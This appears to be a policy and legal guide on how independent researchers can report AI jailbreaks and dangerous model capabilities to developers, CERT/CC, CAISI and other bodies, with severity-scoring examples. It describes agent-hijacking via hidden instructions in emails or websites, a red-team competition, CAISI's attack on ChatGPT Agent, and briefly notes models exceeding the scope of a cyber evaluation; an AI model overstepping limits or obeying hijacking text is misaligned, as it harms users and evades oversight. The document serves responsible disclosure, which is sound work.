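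The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the security research exemption. In October 2026 the Office announced it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had challenged. Renewed exemptions would last until October 2030, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The first comments on new and expanded exemptions are due on 7 December 2026, and the last in March 2027. *Policy Pulse* reported that the community was actively requesting an exemption for AI trustworthiness research in this cycle.

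### Material that is illegal to possess

Some tests are illegal because possessing their output is a crime. US federal law prohibits possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones, and has no general research exception. A person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a defence, but it is too narrow to support a testing programme. A researcher who suspects that an image model will produce such material should not generate it to confirm this. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, such as developers and child-protection charities, check models for this without committing an offence.

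Possessing text generally carries less legal risk in the United States. A federal law on explosives and weapons of mass destruction makes it a crime to distribute instructions if the person intends them to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one. A confidential report to a government evaluator is far from meeting either condition.

British law is stricter. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Parliament amended the section in 2019 to name academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. An independent researcher who kept a chatbot's weapons instructions would probably argue that the work was academic research, but a university affiliation would make that argument much easier.

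### Sending a finding abroad

US export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. If a transcript contains know-how for producing a controlled pathogen or chemical, sending it to the AI Security Institute in London could require a licence. Showing it to a foreign colleague in Boston could also require one, because the rules treat that as an export to the colleague's country. Whether the researcher needs a licence depends on what the transcript contains and where it is going.

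These rules don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research that the researcher intends to publish. The second exclusion doesn't apply to details that a careful researcher never intends to publish, which are the ones an evaluator most needs. The safest course is to send a foreign evaluator a description without the technical content, and to get advice before sending the rest.

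Reports about hacking are easier to share because the controls on technology for intrusion software don't cover disclosing a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix.

These rules may tighten for AI. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department used an export-control directive against Anthropic in June 2026. In July, the department told the White House it was working on an export-control plan for AI technology, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026).

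### Nuclear secrets and the right to publish

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is unusual among the laws that affect sharing because it covers information regardless of who worked it out. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about producing or using their special nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Someone who has never held a security clearance could in principle create it at home or by prompting a model.

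The government tried to enforce the law on Restricted Data in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the law was constitutional. It is a crime to pass Restricted Data to anyone if you have reason to believe that it will harm the United States or give an advantage to "any foreign nation", which includes allies. A researcher who gets plausible weapon-design information from a model should therefore stop and ask the US Department of Energy how to report it before sending it anywhere.

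Outside the nuclear field, the US government can rarely stop a publication in advance. The Supreme Court presumes that an order blocking publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A government evaluator who receives an advance copy of a jailbreak paper can therefore ask the researcher to wait, but would need an exceptional case to get a court order.

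The rule does not prevent prosecution or a lawsuit after publication. It restrains only the government, so a company can still enforce a confidentiality agreement the researcher signed. It also does not help much in Britain, where courts more readily grant injunctions against publishing confidential information.

### Employees, contractors and outsiders

Employees of AI companies have the clearest protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. It protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager inside the company. CAISI should count as a federal authority, but a journalist or the British institute would not.

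SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found the same jailbreak would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The public can report incidents to the state under SB 53, but reporting does not give them an employee's protection.

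The EU's rules cover more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, if they learned of the breach through work. They can report directly to an authority, and they can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action in time or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A contractor who tests models for a developer would probably qualify, but a hobbyist who found the same flaw at home would not.

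In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors, including those who report a company's failure to respond to a serious danger even where no law was broken. It is still a bill, and it would not protect people with no working relationship to the company.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives outsiders one modest protection. Nobody is liable under trade-secret law for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A dangerous jailbreak is not necessarily a violation. But SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so evidence that a safeguard failed might occasionally be evidence that the developer broke the law. The Act does not stop a company from closing the researcher's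 account.

### Voluntary safe harbours

Some companies promise not to sue. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour for good-faith security research in February 2025. Its definition of such research closely follows the Justice Department's, so it has the same gap for AI misuse. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* for security research, updated in January 2026, excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before trying anything borderline.

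Later that month, HackerOne (2026) launched a separate Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to give AI testing clear authorisation and legal protection. CyberScoop reported that companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The authorisation also helps against prosecutors, since it is hard to convict someone of unauthorised access when the owner has authorised it. But a company can only authorise tests of systems it controls, so a researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models needs authorisation from all five. CyberScoop also found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled outside research more tightly.

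The commitments that CyberScoop lists don't include a right to tell a government. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability "to a third party or to the public" without notice from the company. Read literally, this includes government evaluators, so a researcher would have to ask Anthropic before giving them an early confidential report. Anthropic might well agree, because in the same policy it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

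## Which public bodies can receive a demonstration?

An outside researcher's best starting point is usually CERT/CC, which takes reports from anyone and can pass them to every affected company, though it can't require them to fix anything. Government evaluators know more about dangerous model behaviour, but they work mainly through agreements with developers. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the US government opened in July 2026, handles flaws in ordinary software, so most jailbreaks probably fall outside its scope.

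### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests models through voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate their models before release.

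The agreement with xAI could help an outsider, because a warning from CAISI should be harder for the company to overlook than Barton-Cooper's email was.

CAISI doesn't appear to have a public form for reporting dangerous model behaviour. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* is a page for experts who want a federal job, a guest research position or a collaboration with a non-profit. Someone with an urgent jailbreak to report would have to write to CAISI without knowing who would read the message or what they would do with it.

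Outsiders' attacks reach CAISI through competitions. The company Gray Swan ran one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 frontier models. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a website. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants found at least one successful attack on every model. CAISI helped design the analysis and receives data that includes the participants' attack strategies.

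In later tests, some of the attacks also worked on other models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse didn't hold. A researcher who breaks one of the best-defended models should assume that others are vulnerable too, and plan to tell several developers. A competition is a poor channel for that warning because the organisers choose the models and tasks, and the analysis comes afterwards.

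The UK institute also relies on voluntary collaboration with developers, and it is unclear whether it takes unsolicited reports from outsiders. A researcher contacting it should first send a short description with no dangerous detail and ask how to send the rest. The researcher could also reasonably ask how the institute will contain any test, since OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the scope of one of its cyber evaluations in mid-2026.

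Neither evaluator can order a developer to fix a flaw. CAISI's parent department has stronger powers, such as export controls, but CAISI itself has to persuade developers to fix flaws.

### A flaw that OpenAI fixed in one business day

The best example of an evaluator's channel working well is CAISI's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack and got past several of the product's protections. The attack succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported it immediately and the company fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

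Several things made this case easy. Only one company could fix the flaw, and it ran the product on its own servers, so no copies were in circulation. Part of the attack relied on conventional software bugs, which programmers know how to patch. An attack that works half the time is also much easier to confirm than one that works once in a hundred attempts.

CAISI had also found the flaw itself and was already working with OpenAI. The case is good evidence that a developer will act quickly on a clear warning from a government evaluator it knows. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a stranger brought CAISI a finding, because staff would first have to decide whether to trust the report and then reproduce the finding. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models would take even longer to handle.

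### How Executive Order 14409 changed CAISI's role

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gives the job of assessing how well AI models can hack to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

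The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and bars using the section to create a mandatory licence.

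This arrangement does little for independent researchers. The agencies may share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives researchers no way to send findings to the agencies. Because the process is classified, a researcher who shows that a model can break into a network also can't tell whether the NSA already knew.

CAISI keeps much of its work. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't change who assesses whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. NIST's website now describes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears to be CAISI under a new name. Its role is much the same. It is industry's main point of contact for testing, helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and makes voluntary agreements with companies.

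A researcher with a demonstration of hacking ability may find CAISI easier to approach, but the NSA makes the most important decision. CAISI could pass the finding on to the NSA, but the order does not require CAISI to do so or the NSA to reply.

### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the same order required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

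Gold Eagle was built because AI tools now find software bugs faster than people can check and fix them. Several organisations may scan the same program and report the same bug to its maintainers. Gold Eagle collects these reports, checks that the bugs are real and removes duplicates. Engineers from industry and government then decide which fixes are most urgent. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case on CERT/CC's reporting platform (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

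In this system, AI is usually the tool that finds a flaw in something else. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities", and neither it nor the White House's announcement extends the clearinghouse to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A bug that lets an attacker run code through an AI coding assistant could qualify, because the assistant is software. A jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from a chatbot doesn't fit the order's wording, and there may be no patch for Gold Eagle to distribute.

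Gold Eagle also seems better suited to organisations than to individuals. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, tells its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that they can apply by email to take part. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, CISA advises people to keep using CERT/CC's platform for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". An independent researcher should follow that advice even if an AI model helped find the bug.

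Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse coordinates fixes but has no new power to require them. Its ability to keep secrets is harder to judge. At launch, officials told The Record that they were still creating a system to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks. Two weeks later, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found that the government had published no guidance on how it would keep reports confidential.

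The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when the cyber-threat reports they share with the government meet the law's conditions. The public also can't obtain those reports through a freedom-of-information request. K&L Gates warns that these protections are not automatic, and that a report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing with the government.

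The law is also due to expire on 11 December 2026, when the latest of Congress's short extensions ends, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035. A senior White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

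Shane Barney, a former federal security official, thinks uncertainty about legal protection could make companies reluctant to report flaws that have no fix yet. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes him as wanting amendments to protect companies that report voluntarily. If companies with lawyers hesitate for this reason, individuals have at least as much reason to hesitate.

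### Katie Moussouris's criticism of Gold Eagle

Katie Moussouris, who helped Microsoft adopt coordinated disclosure in 2010, argues that the government is working on the wrong problem. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she compares a disclosure programme without a good internal process for handling reports to "an organism without a digestive system". She says finding bugs was never the bottleneck, because people still have to confirm that each bug is real, write a fix and get everyone to install it.

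The main evidence is Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which showed that maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs the company had reported. If most bugs reported by one of the best-resourced AI companies remain unpatched, a clearinghouse that attracts more reports could make the backlog worse.

Moussouris also doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent much duplicate work. It can coordinate only its participants, and other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. Three private groups had set up overlapping services in the previous month. A central office's single list of urgent fixes can't be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because each depends on different systems.

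Luta Security sells advice on handling vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in emphasising process. Still, the figures for Anthropic's reports support the argument fairly well. Moussouris also grants that Gold Eagle could help if it filters out false and duplicate reports before they reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The essay recommends measuring repair rates and times before and after the launch, which would show whether the clearinghouse makes a difference.

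The backlog argument matters less for jailbreaks because a handful of companies run most of the leading models, and each can update its own safeguards without waiting for thousands of customers to install a patch. Getting those companies to respond to reports is a bigger problem than the backlog.

However, Moussouris's warning about theft applies fully here. A central store of unfixed vulnerabilities gives attackers a single valuable target, and so would a store of unfixed jailbreaks. The government's recent record is not reassuring, since CISA left keys to some of its cloud services in a public code repository for six months.

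### CERT/CC and its AI team

CERT/CC takes reports through a website called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. CISA sponsors the site and uses it for its own disclosure programme, so reporting to CERT/CC is fairly close to reporting to the US government. Anyone can use VINCE, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that people can remain anonymous by opening an account with an email address and username that don't identify them. They can still answer questions about the case, though anonymity limits how far they can take part.

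The Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT/CC, also has an AI Security Incident Response Team. The team reviews reports of AI flaws with CERT/CC's staff and looks for other companies with the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who reports a flaw usually isn't "looking across all the vendors" that might share it.

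CERT/CC can also assign a flaw an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which security teams worldwide use to track what they need to fix. When the embargo ends, CERT/CC can publish a notice so that companies it failed to find still hear of the problem.

Jailbreaks can go to CERT/CC, which published a notice about two of them in April 2025. Capability findings fit less well there. If a model gives dangerous biological help without anyone bypassing a safeguard, there may be no flaw to catalogue, and judging the danger requires a biologist. A researcher with such a finding should also take it to a government evaluator.

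CERT/CC can't compel a fix. Its leverage comes from its ability to publish, which a company can't prevent by ignoring it.

Researchers should also know who may see a report. The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, is a federally funded research centre sponsored by the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. According to K&L Gates, such centres must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which makes them good places for companies to send sensitive information. But they owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs. Before uploading the details, anyone who worries that an agency might use an unfixed flaw offensively should ask CERT/CC who can read the case.

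### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is meant to let a researcher write one report and send it to everyone who needs it. It began with Longpre and colleagues' survey of 12 reporting systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and public databases of AI incidents.

The 12 reporting systems differed so much that a report written for one was often of little use to another. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. CERT/CC accepted reports of vulnerabilities, whereas CISA's form accepted reports of security incidents.

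The forms also omitted questions that recipients wanted answered. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model a person used and how they reached it, for example through the developer's website or inside another firm's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, information that recipients considered critical for deciding what to handle first.

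Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, 14 were academics and four came from coordination bodies, including one from CISA. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They found confusing terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team corrected. People who file reports wanted a short form, but those who receive them wanted more detail.

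The resulting form has eight steps. The first has three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last is yes, the form rejects the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

The other answers determine which questions come next. For example, questions about malicious actors appear only if misuse is plausible. Once the reporter has chosen the affected systems, the form links to the relevant companies' policies so that the reporter can identify a rule the model broke. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's own form.

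At the end, FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that recipients' software can read. The reporter can download it and send it by hand, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, so it doesn't create the kind of target that worries Moussouris.

The form preselects recipients based on what the report describes, and these can include public incident databases. This is convenient for reporting a biased chatbot but potentially dangerous for reporting an unfixed jailbreak, so a researcher with a dangerous finding should check the list and remove any recipient that publishes what it receives.

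The delivery system is also unfinished. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026, they called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Until that changes, a researcher should confirm that each recipient got the report.

FLARE-AI removes much of the paperwork but can't make anyone respond. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports in the form that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require, although some of its recipients have their own ways of forwarding reports to the authorities.

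### Regulators in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, but a dangerous result in a researcher's own test is not an incident in the usual sense. The Act's scientific panel is more promising. Its independent experts can alert the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to risks from those models. An outsider can't issue an alert but could try to interest a panel member in a finding. Gleave is one of the panel's experts. FAR.AI has also tested released models for the AI Office, so outside testers already supply it with some evidence.

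An alert could be worth the effort because the AI Office is a regulator, so a developer has more reason to answer it than to answer a stranger. But the route is informal and favours researchers who know the right people. Researchers without those contacts should report to the developers and CERT/CC first, then send the panel member a summary that leaves out the working details of the exploit.

SB 53 requires California to provide a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. The public can use it, so it is more open to outsiders than the European system. It is an obvious place for a researcher to send evidence that criminals have used a jailbreak to cause serious harm. But the word "incident" is again a problem, because a jailbreak that has worked only in the researcher's own tests may not count as one.

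### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to do the work that these bodies now divide between them or leave undone. It would accept jailbreak reports year-round, including from ordinary users. People who submit reports would go through identity checks and agree to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

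The clearinghouse would then grade each jailbreak on a common scale that all the leading developers would help write. Outside specialists would check outputs that looked dangerous. For instance, a chemist could judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work.

After notifying companies and governments under an embargo, the clearinghouse would help developers share defences, for example by storing examples for training their classifiers. Researchers would eventually receive public credit and a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

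CERT/CC comes closest to filling this role, but it lacks a common severity scale for jailbreaks, a bounty, and a standing group of specialists in biological and chemical weapons. CAISI and the UK institute have better access to models but no clear way for outsiders to submit demonstrations. Gold Eagle has government backing but the wrong scope. None of them regularly publishes how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak, information that would help customers and legislators compare companies.

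The proposal's identity checks would exclude people who are willing to report only anonymously, which CERT/CC allows. Developers would pay the bounties and help write the severity scale, so they could gain influence over the body that grades their models. Specialists would also need to see dangerous material, and each additional person who sees it increases the risk of a leak.

Whether to put such a body inside the government is a harder choice. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government clearinghouse, with a legal duty on leading developers to report. Researchers who fear prosecution or dislike sending exploits to intelligence agencies would probably trust an independent clearinghouse more. But without a similar law, developers would have to join voluntarily, and the companies that now ignore reports have the least reason to do so.

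## What should the researcher hand over?

The researcher should give each recipient enough to check the finding and act on it, and leave out any dangerous detail they don't need for that. A developer needs the whole exploit, but a legislator can act on a description of the result. Every recipient needs to know how often the exploit works and whether it gives an attacker anything new.

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that gets AI models to help with hacking. They try it on the leading models of five companies, A to E, using ten hacking tasks on practice software that runs on the researcher's own computers. The models of A, B, C and D help, but E's refuses.

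### The report template

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposes a standard AI flaw report. The reporter identifies the system, gives the times of the tests, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies that the behaviour violates. Tags help the recipient decide how urgently to act. When the flaw is in a model's outputs, the group also recommends statistics on how often the bad output appears. FLARE-AI produces similar reports.

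The template comes with rules borrowed from security research. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers should do no harm to users, safeguard privacy and report responsibly. In return, Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow the rules. A few lines on how the tests followed them are therefore worth adding. The researcher in the example could write that they used their own accounts, attacked only their own machines and handled no personal data.

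A report of a dangerous finding also needs an expert's grading of the outputs, a baseline comparison and instructions for handling the material.

### The claim and the system

The opening claim should cover only what the tests showed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists as one of eight principles for the field that researchers should match the strength of every claim to its measured support. The researcher can claim that the jailbreak got four of five models to help with hacking tasks on practice software, but not that the models could break into a bank, where staff would be watching for intruders.

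The report should give the exact model version, how the researcher accessed it and the time of each test. The times matter because a developer can update a model's classifiers without renaming the model. Automatic switching between models can also mislead a tester. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A researcher who runs hundreds of automated tests and misses the notices could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

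### Evidence that the result repeats

One transcript shows that something happened once. In the example, the researcher makes five attempts at each of the ten tasks, so each model gets 50 attempts:

| Company | Attempts in which the model helped | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43 of 50 (86%) | 74–93% |
| B | 31 of 50 (62%) | 48–74% |
| C | 22 of 50 (44%) | 31–58% |
| D | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6–24% |
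| E | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0–7% |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated as if the attempts were independent. Five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

These numbers help the recipient decide how many times to try the jailbreak. Someone who tried it only five times on D's model would have about an even chance of never seeing it work and might dismiss the report.

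Company E should get a warning too, because zero successes in 50 attempts doesn't prove that its model is immune. If the jailbreak worked in 1 percent of attempts, the researcher would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes in 50. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The researcher should also report results separately for each model, since an average would hide large differences. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI put four leading models through the same tests and estimated what an attacker would have to spend on each before a jailbreak dependably produced help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was jailbroken, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

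### Expert grading and the baseline comparison

A model that stops refusing may still give bad advice. Someone who knows the subject, and preferably didn't design the jailbreak, should grade the outputs without knowing which model produced them. The grader should also record how many outputs were useless, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the good answers has gained less from the model.

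Suppose the grader finds that the jailbroken models produced at least one working attack on eight of the ten tasks. The researcher then gives the same tasks to free hacking tools and an older model that anyone can download. These solve six of the eight, so the jailbreak enabled attacks on two more tasks.

This difference is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and concluded that existing research was too limited to show how much risk those models added. A demonstration without a baseline comparison has the same problem. If a system succeeds at eight tasks, people might have been able to do anywhere from none to all eight without it, and a more dramatic demonstration wouldn't narrow that range.

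Anthropic made such a comparison in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

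This is good evidence that the reported technique added little. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and its account omits how many attempts and what hints the other models got. Finding a bug is much easier when someone has pointed to the right part of the program. A fair comparison gives every tool the same tasks, hints, time and number of attempts, and the researcher should report all of these.

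The baseline of existing tools should leave out any model that the same jailbreak has unlocked. Otherwise, when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company can argue that its own model adds nothing to what the others' jailbroken models already provide. All of them could then dismiss a danger that none of their models would pose if they all fixed the flaw.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

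Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations powerful models for cyber defence. The scale dates from the US government's shutdown of Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity score for software flaws.

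Anthropic published an early version in July 2026. It has four criteria, which the researcher could apply like this:

| Criterion | What it measures | The invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Moderate, because it adds two tasks |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | High, because it works on several types |
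| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into an attack | High for A, where it usually works first time, and low for D |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Arguable |

The assessor adds the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the model had revealed one exceptionally serious vulnerability or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed flaws.

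The baseline comparison matters more than any other part of the evidence, because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. If the free tools had solved all eight tasks, the jailbreak would be rated informational even though it works on four companies' models.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe, but one that does so now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity score should therefore include the date and the tools the assessor used for comparison.

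Discoverability is harder to apply. In Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The researcher in the example found the jailbreak in a weekend by combining two published tricks and has told nobody, so both rules seem to fit. The higher score is safer because someone else could find the same combination just as quickly. The researcher should say how long the discovery took, what it built on and who knows about the jailbreak.

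### Criticisms of the severity score

None of the four criteria counts how many companies are vulnerable. A rival score from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, does. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargeting + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first two terms are the shares of tested vendors and models on which the jailbreak works. Retargeting is the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and fidelity reflects how dangerous the outputs are. Each term runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the jailbreak works on four of five vendors and four of five models, so both shares are 0.8. It works only for hacking, so retargeting is zero under 0DIN's rules. If the average fidelity is 0.7, the score is 10 × (0.2 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.21), or 5.3 out of 10.

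The 0DIN score would still be 5.3 if free tools solved every task, because its formula doesn't include a baseline. It is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, while Anthropic's is more useful for judging how much danger the jailbreak adds. A researcher could reasonably hand over both.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that cybersecurity frameworks such as CVSS cannot model rapid gains in AI capability, because they were built for human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly. Anthropic's moving baseline partly addresses this, but it also means that the same jailbreak gets a lower score as models improve, even though it gives an attacker just as much help. Scores could therefore stay low while ordinary attackers become steadily more capable.

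The most common complaint is about who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework, but they want every developer to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A reporter who disagreed with a developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. That seems a fairly easy way to discourage developers from grading too low, though it depends on them agreeing to publish.

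*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would take more of the decision away from companies. Government agencies and national laboratories would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the United States already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. These levels would apply to models, so someone would still have to grade individual jailbreaks. But a developer would find it harder to call a jailbreak minor if it gave access to something the government had classed as highly hazardous.

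In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, so it is close to Anthropic's draft. OpenAI, which Anthropic hadn't named as a partner, is involved through the Forum, but the Forum is still made up of AI companies.

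For now, the researcher should send a rating and a reason for each criterion, attach the evidence, and avoid arguing over a single total. Anyone who disagrees can then identify the specific judgement they dispute.

### What to withhold, and how to say so

Other people can check a finding most easily if they have everything the researcher used. If the finding is a working jailbreak, the same material also lets them use it to do harm. But withholding the material makes independent checks harder, and they are already rare. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded the papers, but the practice is still unlikely to be common.

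Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels, for evidence that would be dangerous or breach commercial confidentiality if released in full. Openness is the default. To meet the standard, a researcher who withholds anything must list it, justify withholding it, describe the precautions and how someone could get access, and state when they will reconsider.

For the invented jailbreak, that could take four sentences. The researcher is withholding the prompts and the working attack code. Either could help an attacker until the flaw is fixed. Staff at the vulnerable companies and at a government evaluator can get both through an encrypted channel if they agree not to pass them on. The researcher will review the decision when all the companies have patched their models or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

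The review should treat each item separately. Once the models are patched, the prompts may be fairly safe to release, but the attack code would still work against any similar software. Every version of the report can include a note telling readers what has been left out and who has seen it.

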